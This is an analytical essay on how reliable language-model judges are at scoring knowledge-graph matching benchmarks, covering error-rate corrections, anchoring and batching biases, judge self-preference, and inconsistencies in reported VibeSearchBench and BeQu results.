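Seed agreed least with the experts overall but gives the most accurate recall here, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections almost cancel out. In a graph of 298 triples with a true recall of 0.30, Qwen would wrongly accept about four triples and wrongly reject fewer than one, so its errors don't cancel out. When most triples are not covered, specificity affects the score more than sensitivity does.

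Wrong acceptances can raise precision too, because each one comes with at least one supporting triple, which may support nothing else. If an agent returned 300 triples and 75 of them truly supported something, four wrong acceptances with two new supporting triples each would raise precision from 25.0% to 27.7%. The published checks don't show how often this happens.

The calculation assumes that the "covered" column in the experts' table is sensitivity. This is the natural reading, but *VibeSearchBench* doesn't define the column, which could also be the share of the judge's "covered" verdicts that the experts accepted. In that case, Qwen's observed recall of 0.311 would mean a true recall of about 0.322 (0.311 × 0.9936 + 0.689 × 0.0184), so the judge would be slightly too strict instead of slightly too lenient. The difference is small here, but counts for all four combinations of judge and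 expert labels would have shown which reading is correct.

The judge that is right 83% of the time in both classes reports a recall that is a third too high, but Gemma probably does not err this way. A judge that wrongly accepted 17% of uncovered triples would report a recall of at least 0.17 for every model, even one that found nothing. The weakest model in BeQu had a recall of only 0.056, so Gemma's specificity for that model must have been at least 94%. When Gemma disagreed with people on recall, it therefore probably rejected covered triples more often than it accepted uncovered ones, like the strict judge, whose reported recall is too low.

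### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true recall:

r = (observed recall + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the strict judge, this gives (0.254 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.30, the correct value. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The judge's errors multiply the true difference between two systems by the divisor. For the strict judge the divisor is 0.78, so two systems whose true recall differs by 10 points will appear 7.8 points apart. Their order stays the same as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates for both.

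That condition can easily fail. Suppose systems A and B both have a true recall of 0.30, but A states each fact in one triple and B spreads many facts over chains of triples. The judge's specificity is 0.98 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B because it misses some chains. The observed recall is then 0.299 for A and 0.254 for B. A researcher who corrected both scores with the average sensitivity, 0.875, would get 0.326 for A and 0.274 for B. The correction widens the false gap from 4.5 points to 5.3 because it divides both scores by the same number below 1.

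Measured error rates can vary a lot with the material. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, asked four language models whether the triples in three knowledge graphs were true. The models had to answer from memory, which is a different task from judging coverage, but the same formula applies, with the share of true triples in place of recall. These are the results for DeepSeek V3:

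| Knowledge graph | Triples that are true | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL (sports facts) | 91% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| DBpedia (many topics) | 85% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| FactBench (with deliberate errors) | 28% | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On DBpedia, the formula gives an observed accuracy of 0.469, while the true accuracy is 0.85. The observed figure is about 45% too low in relative terms, which matches the paper's statement that estimates from models alone can be off by up to 45%. Correcting the DBpedia figure with DeepSeek's error rates on NELL gives (0.469 + 0.65 − 1) ÷ (0.82 + 0.65 − 1), or 0.253, which is even further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected figure.

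A benchmark maker should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each tested system, and probably for each kind of task. Even an excellent average over 50 trajectories from seven models is not enough for this.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges can reduce errors that are peculiar to one model. *BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026), a study of a system that predicts facts missing from a knowledge graph, included an audit in which three commercial models judged what a set of textual evidence showed. The researchers fixed the evidence beforehand, so disagreements could not come from judges finding different web pages. The method isn't cheap, since the extended experiments took about 80,000 judge calls.

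If three judges are each right 83% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 92% of the time. The vote is no more accurate than a single judge if all three always make the same errors, and it costs three times as much.

BeQu's figures suggest that judges share many errors. If Gemma and another judge were each right 83% of the time and made independent errors, they would give the same label on at most 72% of triples (0.83² + 0.17²). The kappa of 0.721 implies about 87% agreement. Either the models tend to make the same mistakes, or they are right in some cases where the human label is wrong. Both are plausible. To find out, a person would have to re-examine the triples on which the models agree with each other but not with the annotator.

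The voting rule also changes the score. If three independent judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.83 and the true recall is 0.25, a majority vote gives an observed recall of 0.288. Requiring all three judges to accept a triple lowers the observed recall to 0.147, because the panel then rarely accepts an uncovered triple but misses 43% of the covered ones. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, or they could pick the one that favours their own system.

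### Keeping people as the source of labels

Researchers can also use the judge only to decide which triples people should label, and calculate the score from those labels. Marchesin and colleagues do this to estimate how accurate a knowledge graph is. Four language models vote on whether each triple is true. A program averages the votes across each subject's triples and sorts the subjects into at most ten groups with similar averages. People then label triples sampled from every group, in proportion to the group's size, until the margin of error is no more than 5 percentage points.

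This method, called stratified sampling, saves work because triples within a group tend to be alike, so a few labels are enough to describe each group. It reduced human labelling by 11% to 54% on real graphs. If the models vote badly, the triples within each group are less alike and people have to label more of them, but the estimate remains unbiased because no model's vote counts as a label.

The same idea would work for recall. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.83 has labelled a system's ground-truth triples, the true recall is 0.25 and the observed recall is 0.335. The researchers can afford 200 expert labels. They take 100 triples that the judge called covered and 100 that it called uncovered, and the experts find that 62 of the first hundred and 6 of the second are really covered. The estimate is 0.335 × 0.62 + 0.665 × 0.06, or about 0.25. Other ways of using 200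 labels give wider confidence intervals:

| Use of the 200 labels | Estimated recall | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the judge's error rates on a random sample, then correct its score | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Ignore the judge and use the random sample's labels directly | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Sample from the judge's two groups | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

With a judge this weak, correcting its score is less precise than ignoring it, because small errors in the measured specificity have a large effect on the result. A judge as good as those in *VibeSearchBench* would do much better. The intervals also assume that errors on different triples are independent. Spreading the 200 triples over many tasks, instead of taking them all from a few graphs, would bring the errors closer to independence.

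Sampling from the judge's groups does not assume the judge has the same error rates on every system, since the experts label a separate sample for each one. This makes it better than a single correction for comparing agents that state facts in different ways. It takes more expert time, because an expert has to search the whole predicted graph before calling a triple uncovered. At two minutes per triple, 200 labels would take just under seven hours for each system.

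## Experiments that change what the judge sees

An error rate measures how often a judge is wrong. To find out why, researchers change one feature of the judge's input and keep the facts the same. If the verdict changes, the judge was responding to something other than the facts. None of the experiments below compares a predicted graph with a ground-truth graph, so their results apply to graph matching only by analogy.

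### Showing the judge a decision

Entity alignment means deciding whether entries in two knowledge graphs name the same thing. DBpedia and Wikidata, two graphs of general knowledge, both have an entry called "The Fast and the Furious", but one is for the 2001 film and the other is for the whole series. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) tested whether language models can check the decisions of entity alignment programs.

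The study used three judges (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7) and four systems: EasyEA, NeuSymEA and a cut-down version of each. Two of the three datasets pair DBpedia with another general graph, Wikidata or YAGO. The third pairs two medical vocabularies, MeSH and SNOMED CT. For each combination, the judge saw 500 pairs of entries with the system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified it. In another version, the judge saw no decision and scored how likely the two entries were to refer to the same thing.

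The study measures discrimination by ROC-AUC, which pairs every correct decision with every incorrect one and gives the share of pairs in which the correct decision has the higher score. Ties count as half. A perfect judge gets 1, random scores give about 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means the judge tends to score incorrect decisions higher than correct ones.

When the judge could see the decision, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. When it could not, ROC-AUC was 0.98 to 1.00 for NeuSymEA on pairs with distinctive names and 0.93 to 0.95 on biomedical pairs. Ravideshik and Kejriwal attribute the difference to anchor bias, in which the judge justifies the decision it is shown instead of checking it.

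Two problems weaken this comparison. The study acknowledges that hiding the decision also changed the task from reviewing a decision to making one. The published tables also suggest that the low figures don't measure what they are supposed to. On DBpedia and YAGO, NeuSymEA's matches are right about 97% of the time, and its non-matches are random pairs of entries, which almost never refer to the same thing. Nearly 99% of the 500 decisions should therefore be correct, and a judge that approved all of them should have a precision of about 0.99. GPT-4o approved practically every decision that the study counted as correct, yet its precision was 0.50. The study would get that result if it counted only the 250 "match" decisions as correct.

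If so, a ROC-AUC below 0.5 means only that the judge scored non-matches above matches. In the condition with a ROC-AUC of 0.12, GPT-4o's average scores for the two groups differed by just 1.1 points. A judge that gave 10 to every correct non-match and 9 to every correct match would have a ROC-AUC of 0 by this method, even though it approved every correct decision.

Hiding the decision did not always help either. For EasyEA on DBpedia and YAGO, ROC-AUC without the decision was only 0.47 to 0.53. In the study's example of the film and the series, the shared name led the judge to score the correct "non-match" decision 3 out of 10 and, when the decision was hidden, to predict a match with a score of 8.

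### Flipping the decision

In the study's other, cleaner test, the researchers kept all the evidence about a pair and switched the visible decision from "match" to "non-match" or the reverse. With a detailed prompt, the score moved by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge, dataset and system. With a short prompt, it moved that much in 76% to 100%.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal warn that some of this movement is proper. The judge is scoring the decision, so its score should fall when a correct decision becomes incorrect. To look for bias, they also counted how often the score moved towards the new label, meaning down after a switch to "non-match" and up after a switch to "match". If all the original decisions were correct, an ideal judge would lower its score after every switch. In a balanced sample, exactly half of those changes would be towards the new label.

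When Claude Opus 4.7 judged EasyEA's decisions about DBpedia and Wikidata, its score moved by more than 2 points in 99% of pairs and towards the new label in 50%. With the detailed prompt, scores moved towards the new label in 50% of pairs or fewer for 12 of the 15 combinations. The clearest sign of anchoring came from EasyEA on DBpedia and YAGO with the short prompt, where scores moved towards the new label in 70% to 80% of pairs.

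Stronger judges reacted more to the flips, which the study calls a paradox. They may simply have been better at noticing that a decision had become wrong. Claude's scores were also the closest to the two human annotators' scores.

A graph-matching judge normally sees no earlier verdict that could influence its own. The published description of *VibeSearchBench* mentions none among the material given to the judge. Anchoring could return if a second model were asked to review the first model's verdicts. A second judge that never saw those verdicts would be more independent.

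### Removing the names

Ravideshik and Kejriwal also replaced the names of the entries with anonymous labels in 500 true matches from each dataset. On the biomedical pairs, the score fell by more than 2 points in 61% to 69% of cases for six of the nine combinations of judge and prompt, and in 18% to 48% for the other three. On the general graphs, it fell that much in at most 16% of cases. Removing up to half of the other evidence had little effect on the biomedical pairs, with large falls in at most 7% of cases.

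The judges therefore relied heavily on medical names. That isn't necessarily a bias, because two vocabularies that both use the term "myocardial infarction" probably mean the same disease. All the pairs were true matches, so the test can't show whether familiar names also led the judges to accept false matches.

Relying on names in graph matching could make the judge miss some matches and accept false ones. If an agent gives a little-known studio's name in Czech and the answer key has it in English, the judge may label a covered triple "not covered". If the agent reports facts about the first Kingdom Come: Deliverance under a shortened title, the judge may count them as facts about the sequel.

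### Order and position

A predicted graph can have several hundred triples. A judge that attends less to the middle of a long list might miss the one triple that supports a fact and wrongly return "not covered". Shuffling the triples and judging them again would reveal this, since their order has no meaning.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal shuffled the evidence about each pair of entries. Across 27 combinations of judge, dataset and prompt, the score fell by more than 2 points in at most 8% of pairs, and in 25 of the combinations it did so in under 5%. But their inputs were short, averaging about 370 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the short prompt, including the instructions. A predicted graph with 300 triples would need 6,000 tokens at 20 tokens per triple.

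The order of the possible answers can matter too. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges tend to prefer score options at particular positions in a list, and that the preferred position varies between models. When a prompt covered several criteria, their order also changed the scores. A judge that favoured first options could give too much credit in BeQu, the benchmark by Giordano and Razniewski, by returning a false "covered", because the prompt always lists "entails" first among the three answers.

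As a remedy, Xu and colleagues tested repeating the judgement with the options in different random orders. A few repetitions reduced the error for most models, although agreement with people improved mainly for the strongly biased ones. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) used a similar safeguard for scoring written answers. The judge scores each answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped the second time, and a program averages the two scores.

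Other researchers rely on instructions to the judge. In *FinReflectKG*, Dimino, Arun and colleagues (2025) built FinReflectKG-EvalBench, a benchmark in which a judge checks triples extracted from American companies' annual reports. The prompt tells the judge not to let a sentence's position in the report affect its verdict, and includes similar rules about leniency, length and outside knowledge. These rules are sensible, but the study includes no run without them, so their effect is untested. It also presents the method as a reliable alternative to human annotation without comparing it with human labels.

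### Several facts in one batch

Judging 20 ground-truth triples in one prompt saves money because the judge reads the predicted graph once instead of 20 times, but the verdict on one triple can then depend on the other 19. If an agent missed a game's price, graphics card and studio, a run of "not covered" verdicts might lead the judge to reject the next triple about that game, even though the agent found it.

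Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured such effects in *Judged in Company*, using 2,000 items per task and batches of 25. One task, grading students' short answers against a reference answer, resembles checking a predicted triple against a key. In one example, a student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. A model graded the answer correct when given the answer alone, partly correct in two random batches, and correct in a third.

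This table shows how many decisions changed in the grading task and in a second task about harmful comments. The ranges cover five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

| Change to the input | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Renamed item labels or a reworded instruction, whichever had the larger effect | 4–8% |
| A new random batch | 11–22% |
| Same neighbours, but with earlier verdicts from another batch | 7–23% |
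| Same earlier verdicts, but with neighbours from another batch | 9–26% |

The third row describes a kind of anchoring that can occur in graph matching. The judge writes its verdicts one after another, so its input for each new triple includes its earlier verdicts. Items at the start of a batch were more stable. When the researchers kept an item first and reordered most of the others, 4% of decisions changed, compared with 10% to 12% at the other positions they checked.

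Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions in a new batch. On the easy task of telling good reviews from bad ones, the five smaller models changed only 3% to 4%. Many verdicts in graph matching are easy too, so the unstable ones are probably concentrated among chains and partial matches.

Random changes matter less for a benchmark's average than for a single fact. Suppose a new set of batches changes 30 of the 298 verdicts in a task, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower recall. Recall for that task would typically move by about 1.8 percentage points (√30 ÷ 298). Average recall over 200 such tasks would typically move by about 0.13 points.

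Batching can make one judge stricter and another more lenient. In the grading task, it cut the share of answers that Qwen3-4B marked correct from 43% to 34% but raised Gemma 4's share from 46% to 48%. These systematic shifts do not average out, and they are hard to detect with an ordinary accuracy check because the five models' ROC-AUC against human labels changed by no more than 0.033 in the two tasks.

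*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judging one criterion at a time with judging the criteria in a batch, on open-ended writing and similar tasks.

Batching led a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, to accept a larger share of both met and unmet criteria. In graph matching, accepting more unmet criteria would mean more false "covered" verdicts. The effects on a larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, were smaller. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight settings.

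Large current models also score lower when they judge several criteria in one call. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested six judges, including Kimi K2.6 and Seed2.0 Pro, two of the three judges that experts checked for *VibeSearchBench*. On research tasks, putting two to four criteria in one call instead of one lowered Kimi's overall score by 1.1 to 2.6 points and Seed's by 0.2 to 4.9. On coding tasks, with two to five criteria per call, the losses reached 31 points for Kimi and 26 for Seed. The research tasks are more like graph matching, but a batch of ground-truth triples can be much longer than four items.

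Voting helps only partly. Xie and Alanwar had the five smaller models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, but 52% to 60% of the changes between one set of batches and another remained. Even the majority over 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, though, the batched majority agreed with the human label in more than half of these cases, so the verdict on the item alone is not always the better one.

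Judging each triple in its own prompt removes the influence of its neighbours by design. The cost depends on caching, which lets a provider reuse text that the model has already processed and charge less for it. Suppose the instructions and predicted graph take 6,000 tokens, each ground-truth triple takes 20, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Using Xie and Alanwar's formulas, which leave out the judge's output and the cost of first storing the text, the cost per triple in full-price tokens is:

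| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One triple per prompt, cached graph | 0.1 × 6,000 + 20 | 620 |
| Batch of 20, no cache | 6,000 ÷ 20 + 20 | 320 |
| Batch of 20, cached graph | 0.1 × 6,000 ÷ 20 + 20 | 50 |

Separate prompts would therefore cost about 12 times as much as cached batches. A team that runs the judge on its own computers can reuse the graph almost for free, which removes most of the difference in cost. A cheaper compromise is to judge a sample of triples both ways and report how many verdicts differ.

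### Length and wording

A triple's tail can be long enough to contain all the words of a ground-truth triple without stating the fact, and a judge that favors detail may wrongly return "covered". A judge may also wrongly return "not covered" for a correct triple whose relation is terse or unusual, such as "eng" for "uses engine".

Ravideshik and Kejriwal tested the effect of wording by rewriting the structured evidence about each pair of entries as prose. In 24 of the 27 combinations, the score fell by more than 2 points for at most 4% of pairs. In the other three, all using GPT-4o mini with the detailed prompt, the figure was 5% to 9%. This is reassuring about false rejections, but the test doesn't measure false acceptances because it used only true matches and counted only falls in score.

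A judge that ignores wording must still detect changes in the facts. *Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing or replacing nodes or links in small knowledge graphs and having a language model write texts from the original and altered versions. The judge had to distinguish two wordings of the same graph from texts with different facts. Many methods had more trouble with altered links than with altered nodes. When a node was missing, older methods based on shared words or embeddings did better than most of the language models. In graph matching, a judge that overlooks a missing node could wrongly return "covered". However, the test used paragraphs instead of lists of triples, and its models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

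Dimino and colleagues tell their judge to ignore the length of a triple, another rule they adopted without testing it. A simple test would be to add irrelevant words to the predicted triples, such as "a role-playing game" after each game's title, and count how many verdicts change.

### The judge's own model family

Even without knowing which model produced a graph, the judge in a graph benchmark may accept some wordings more readily than others. It will return more false "covered" verdicts for its own model family if it readily accepts the relation names that family tends to use, and more false "not covered" verdicts for another family if it is less willing to accept that family's names.

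All three judges experts checked for *VibeSearchBench* are also among the seven models the benchmark ranks. Even a slight preference for their own answers could affect the order. In one of the benchmark's two set-ups, only half a point of F1 separates Qwen3.5, one of the judges, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts' sample is too small to reveal such a preference.

Another comparison, from a question-answering study described below, provides only weak evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo built the knowledge graph and was still the harsher of two judges, but a different model wrote the final answers, so little of GPT-3.5's own wording may have remained.

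A direct test would have several judges score the same graphs from several models. Suppose the Qwen judge gives Qwen's graphs a recall of 0.27 and Kimi's 0.26, while the Kimi judge gives them 0.25 and 0.26. Each judge ranks its own family first. The Qwen judge scores Qwen's graphs 0.02 higher than the Kimi judge does but scores Kimi's graphs the same, so the difference is not general leniency. Human labels, or a judge from a family outside the ranking, could help show which of the two is biased.

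### Knowledge from training

A judge that has learned in training who developed a game can supply a link that the agent never found and wrongly return "covered". It can also favor what it learned over the answer key, a tendency that *Judging Against the Reference* and *Task Matters* describe in other settings. For example, if an agent repeated the key's wrong date for Newton's *Method of Fluxions*, the judge might reject the triple even though it is covered.

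Some prompts forbid outside knowledge as a safeguard, including those of Dimino and colleagues and those in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*. However, telling a model to ignore what it knows may not work.

The entity-alignment study offers a rough test. Two of its three prompts ordered the judge to treat every entry as if it had never heard of it. If the order worked, one might expect the judges to depend less on names. This table shows how often the score for a biomedical pair fell by more than 2 points when the researchers removed the names:

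| Judge | No ban, decision visible | Ban, decision visible | Ban, decision hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 18% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 69% | 61% |

When the decision was visible, the two OpenAI models depended less on names under the prompt with the ban, while Claude depended on them more. When the decision was hidden, no judge depended less on names under that prompt. The prompts also differed in length and in the reasoning steps they required, and names are partly legitimate evidence, so the results don't isolate the effect of the ban, but they give little reason to assume that it works.

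Dimino and colleagues also tell their judge to answer "no" whenever it is uncertain. This should reduce false "covered" verdicts but increase false "not covered" ones, like those BeQu's judge gave when it rejected facts for not being explicit.

A better test for graph matching would use invented names. In the worked example, one could replace Warhorse Studios, the game and CryEngine V with made-up names in both graphs. The verdicts should stay the same, because the chain from studio to game to engine is intact. One could then delete the triple that names the developer, both in the version with real names and in the version with invented ones. The engine fact is then no longer covered in either version, so a judge that accepts it with the real names but rejects it with the invented ones must be using its memory.

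### Replacing the judge

The largest change to a judge's verdicts may come from using a different model. In *Interpretable Question Answering with Knowledge Graphs*, Aneja, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used the same prompt to have two models judge the same answers from their system, which answers questions from a knowledge graph. On 194 questions about a contract document, Llama 3.2 accepted 89.6% of the answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 78.3%, a difference of about 22 answers. When the researchers reworded the questions to test the system, its measured accuracy fell by 4 points with one judge and 6 with the other. Switching judges therefore changed the score about twice as much as rewording the questions did.

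The gap was wider on CRAG, a public benchmark. Over 2,398 valid questions, the system scored 71.9% with Llama as the judge and 54.4% with GPT-3.5. Aneja and colleagues compare their results with a previously reported accuracy of 63%, which is about 9 points below the Llama score and about 9 points above the GPT-3.5 score.

The prompt asked for a "generous evaluator" that accepts partial matches, so the degree of leniency depended on the model. Stricter instructions might narrow the gap. Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. Both models are old, and the answers were short texts instead of triples.

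A comparison on triples shows that similar totals can hide different verdicts. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), three judges used web searches to decide whether triples were true:

| Judge | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

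The study attributes much of the difference to Llama's search queries, which followed a fixed template, while the other two models wrote their own. A score that credits only "true" triples would differ by less than 8 points between the judges, but an estimate of how often the system makes things up would differ more than tenfold.

A newer judge is not always better. Han and colleagues had 54 models score the same 1,994 written answers against references, and compared the scores with those of three human annotators. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation with the human average, at 0.88, while GPT-5's chat version had 0.81. When a benchmark switches to a newer judge, its maintainers therefore need to rescore old outputs, or the change of judge could look like progress in the systems being ranked.

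## What graph-matching benchmarks have reported

Scores on graph-matching benchmarks have been low so far. A model can score low because it found few facts, but also because it arranged them differently from the annotators, reported unwanted facts or made a formatting mistake. The published breakdowns partly separate these causes.

### *VibeSearchBench* in May 2026

The makers of *VibeSearchBench* tested seven models in two set-ups. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools such as a search engine. OpenClaw is a personal-assistant program that adds features such as long-term memory and helper agents. These percentages are averages over professional and everyday tasks:

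| Model | Precision, ReAct | Recall, ReAct | F1, ReAct | F1, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.9 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.8 | 32.5 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.6 | 20.6 | 23.5 | 23.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 24.2 | 26.3 | 23.2 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.0 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

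Each F1 score is an average over tasks, so it is slightly lower than the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

Claude's 30.3 was the best result in May, but these models are no longer the newest, and current models may do better. On November 11, 2026, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a coding leaderboard, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and Gemini 4 Argon third.

Claude found more of the answer key than Gemini, but a larger share of Gemini's results was useful. Gemini opened a web page only about once in every 20 professional tasks and otherwise relied on the excerpts in search results. On everyday tasks, its recall was 34% in runs where it opened at least one page and 22% in the others.

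Some of the missing recall comes from how the conversations ran rather than from graph matching. Almost no run reached the end of the simulated user's script, so the answer key includes facts the user never requested. Some conversations also exceeded the models' context windows, so the program compressed the earlier parts. This happened in 72% of GPT-5.4's ReAct runs. On professional tasks, the model's F1 was 0.248 without compression, 0.185 after one compression and 0.117 after two or more, though harder tasks probably also lead to longer conversations.

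The size of the answer key may affect precision. In both set-ups, all seven models had lower precision on everyday tasks than on professional ones, although their recall on everyday tasks was higher in 13 of the 14 comparisons. Everyday keys are about 40% smaller on average, so if an agent returns equally long lists for both kinds of task, its everyday lists have fewer facts in the key to match.

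### Relations with 0% and 100% coverage

The benchmark's makers also published coverage rates for eight relations, using Kimi's graphs for 100 professional tasks:

| Relation | Type, according to the makers | Cases | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| case_participated | Organisational | 63 | 0% |
| includes_phase | Hierarchical | 24 | 0% |
| theoretical_contribution | Organisational | 21 | 0% |
| representative_benchmark | Categorical | 18 | 0% |
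| participating_country | Factual | 51 | 100% |
| jurisdiction_source | Factual | 27 | 100% |
| restructuring_year | Factual | 15 | 100% |
| designated_arbitration_institution | Factual | 6 | 100% |

They conclude that models can extract facts but fail to organise them. The table is weak evidence for this because it shows only 225 selected cases, while the professional keys contain about 37,400 triples. All eight counts are multiples of three, so the cases may be three runs over the same 75 triples. Annotators chose their own relation names for each task, so all the "case_participated" triples could come from one task that Kimi failed for another reason. That name also sounds like an ordinary fact about who took part in a case.

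The industrial-policy example mentioned earlier shows the problem more clearly. In full, the key's triple is:

(Evolution of Industrial Policy, theoretical foundations dimension, Theoretical Foundations of Industrial Policy)

The models returned triples like this one:

(Industrial Policy, has_theoretical_foundation, Market Failure)

The predicted triple is not a direct match, because it ends in a theory and the key's triple ends in a heading. It does not subsume the key's triple either. If market failure is a theoretical foundation of industrial policy, then industrial policy has theoretical foundations, but an account of its evolution need not have a part with that title. Adding more theories would not help, because the predicted graph would still have no node for the heading, so no chain could reach it. A careful judge should therefore reject the triple, however tolerant it is of different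 wording.

To get credit, the agent would have to come up with the annotators' heading or something close to it. The extraction prompt covers specific entities, such as products, institutions and people, and the attributes the user asked about, but it doesn't mention headings or categories. The models may be able to organise a subject well when asked to.

The calculus graph, which has 5 main themes, 23 subtopics and 349 triples, gives an idea of how much missing the headings can lower recall. If each theme and subtopic has one triple linking it to the level above, 28 triples, or 8%, only connect headings. An agent that missed those but found all the others would have a recall of 92%. Missed headings alone therefore can't explain why Claude's recall on professional tasks was only 33% in ReAct.

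The agent loses more credit if the judge also rejects concrete facts because the key attaches them to a heading. For example, if the key has (Precursors of Calculus, precursor_figure, Archimedes), an agent might write (Archimedes, anticipated, calculus), which a judge can accept if it treats the heading as an ordinary description. The triple (Newton and the Fluxion System, representative_figure, Isaac Newton) is harder to match because the fact is partly about the title of a subtopic.

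### Unsupported triples that may be true

Bibliographic details almost never supported anything in the key. In the first 100 professional tasks, 119 of Claude's 120 triples giving a volume and page supported nothing. The same was true of 77 of Kimi's 78 page triples and 58 of its 59 triples giving a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Many of these details may well be correct, but the user did not ask for them.

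The published counts are too small to support the makers' claim that bibliographic details are the main cause of Claude's low precision on professional tasks. If each covered fact had one supporting triple, Claude's precision and recall in the main results would imply about 445 predicted triples per task, about 320 of them unsupported. Over 100 tasks, that would be about 32,000 unsupported triples, and the 119 volume-and-page triples would be less than 0.4% of them. Bibliographic details could be the main cause only if Claude had listed thousands more of them under other relation names.

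Claude also returned 154 triples with the relation "core_contribution", and 146 of them supported nothing in the answer keys. The benchmark's makers describe these triples as subjective assessments that the user did not request. Yet the answer keys contain a similar relation, "theoretical_contribution", which Kimi's graphs never covered. The models and the annotators may have listed different contributions, or the judge may have been too strict. The two figures come from different models and possibly different tasks, so someone would have to read the triples to find out.

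An unsupported triple can also be false, but other research suggests that false triples can be rare. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, one author checked 200 triples that a language model had generated, and a second author checked 100 of the same triples. They rated 94.5% and 90% as true, respectively, and 2% and 1% as false, with the rest in between. These rates may not apply to search agents. For *VibeSearchBench*, experts could label a sample of unsupported triples as false, true but unwanted, or relevant but missing from the key, and only the last group would count as benchmark errors.

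### Zero scores and conflicting figures

Seed2.0 Pro scored zero in 28 ReAct runs, mostly because its output was not valid JSON, the data format the prompt requires. It left out colons, for example, or used the wrong field names. The other models had between three and seven zeros each. If every model attempted all 200 tasks three times, the 28 runs are about 5% of Seed's total. Excluding them would raise its F1 from 23.2 to about 24.4, enough to overtake Gemini. A program that repaired simple syntax errors would have let the judge score what Seed had found.

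One run returned 237 triples but scored zero. The paper describes this as a case of "complete schema misalignment". That explanation is odd because the benchmark has no fixed schema and its judge is supposed to tolerate different wording. The agent may have researched the wrong subject, or the judge may have been too strict.

Claude's results are also inconsistent. The error analysis gives its precision on professional tasks as 13.7%, while the results table gives 28.15% for ReAct. The table's F1 of 29.79% also conflicts with the lower figure, because an average precision of 13.7% would limit average F1 to 24.1% even with perfect recall.

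The results table and the error analysis probably use different runs or different scoring. The error analysis groups the professional runs by the number of user turns. Claude's average F1 is at most 0.203 in every group, while Kimi's is at least 0.222. Kimi therefore beats Claude there, although Claude leads by 2.7 points in the results table. Gemini's page visits per professional task also differ, at 0.05 in one table and 1.1 in the error analysis. Until the makers explain these differences, Claude's first place in ReAct is doubtful. The error analysis does not cover the OpenClaw runs, which include Claude's best score.

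### Differences between runs

A model's reported best-run F1 is about 4 to 6 points above its average. "Best run" could mean the best complete pass through the tasks or the best attempt at each task, and the two can give very different scores.

With three runs, the best is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, so a gap of 5 points implies a standard deviation of about 6. If each run were a complete pass through 100 tasks, scores on individual tasks would need a standard deviation of about 60, assuming they vary independently. That is impossible when F1 runs from 0 to 100 and averages about 25. The makers must therefore have taken the best attempt at each task, or something close to it.

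On that reading, random variation between runs has little effect on the benchmark's averages. Over 200 tasks and three runs, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.35 points. Claude's 2.7-point lead over DeepSeek in OpenClaw is far larger than this, but the half-point gap between Gemini and Qwen could easily be chance. Using a different set of tasks could change the scores more than repeating the runs.

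The makers recommend best-run scores as a measure of what each model can do, but the best score tends to rise with the number of runs. The average is closer to what a user would get, because a user who has three graphs and no answer key can't tell which is best.

### BeQu in October 2026

Giordano and Razniewski ran 20 models five times each on the October 2026 version of BeQu, in which the models don't search the web. GPT-5.4 came first with an average F1 of 0.378, although it came last on *VibeSearchBench*. Three models appear in both rankings. Their order on *VibeSearchBench* is Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, and on BeQu it is reversed. BeQu uses only one prompt per subject, so GPT-5.4's trouble with long conversations doesn't arise.

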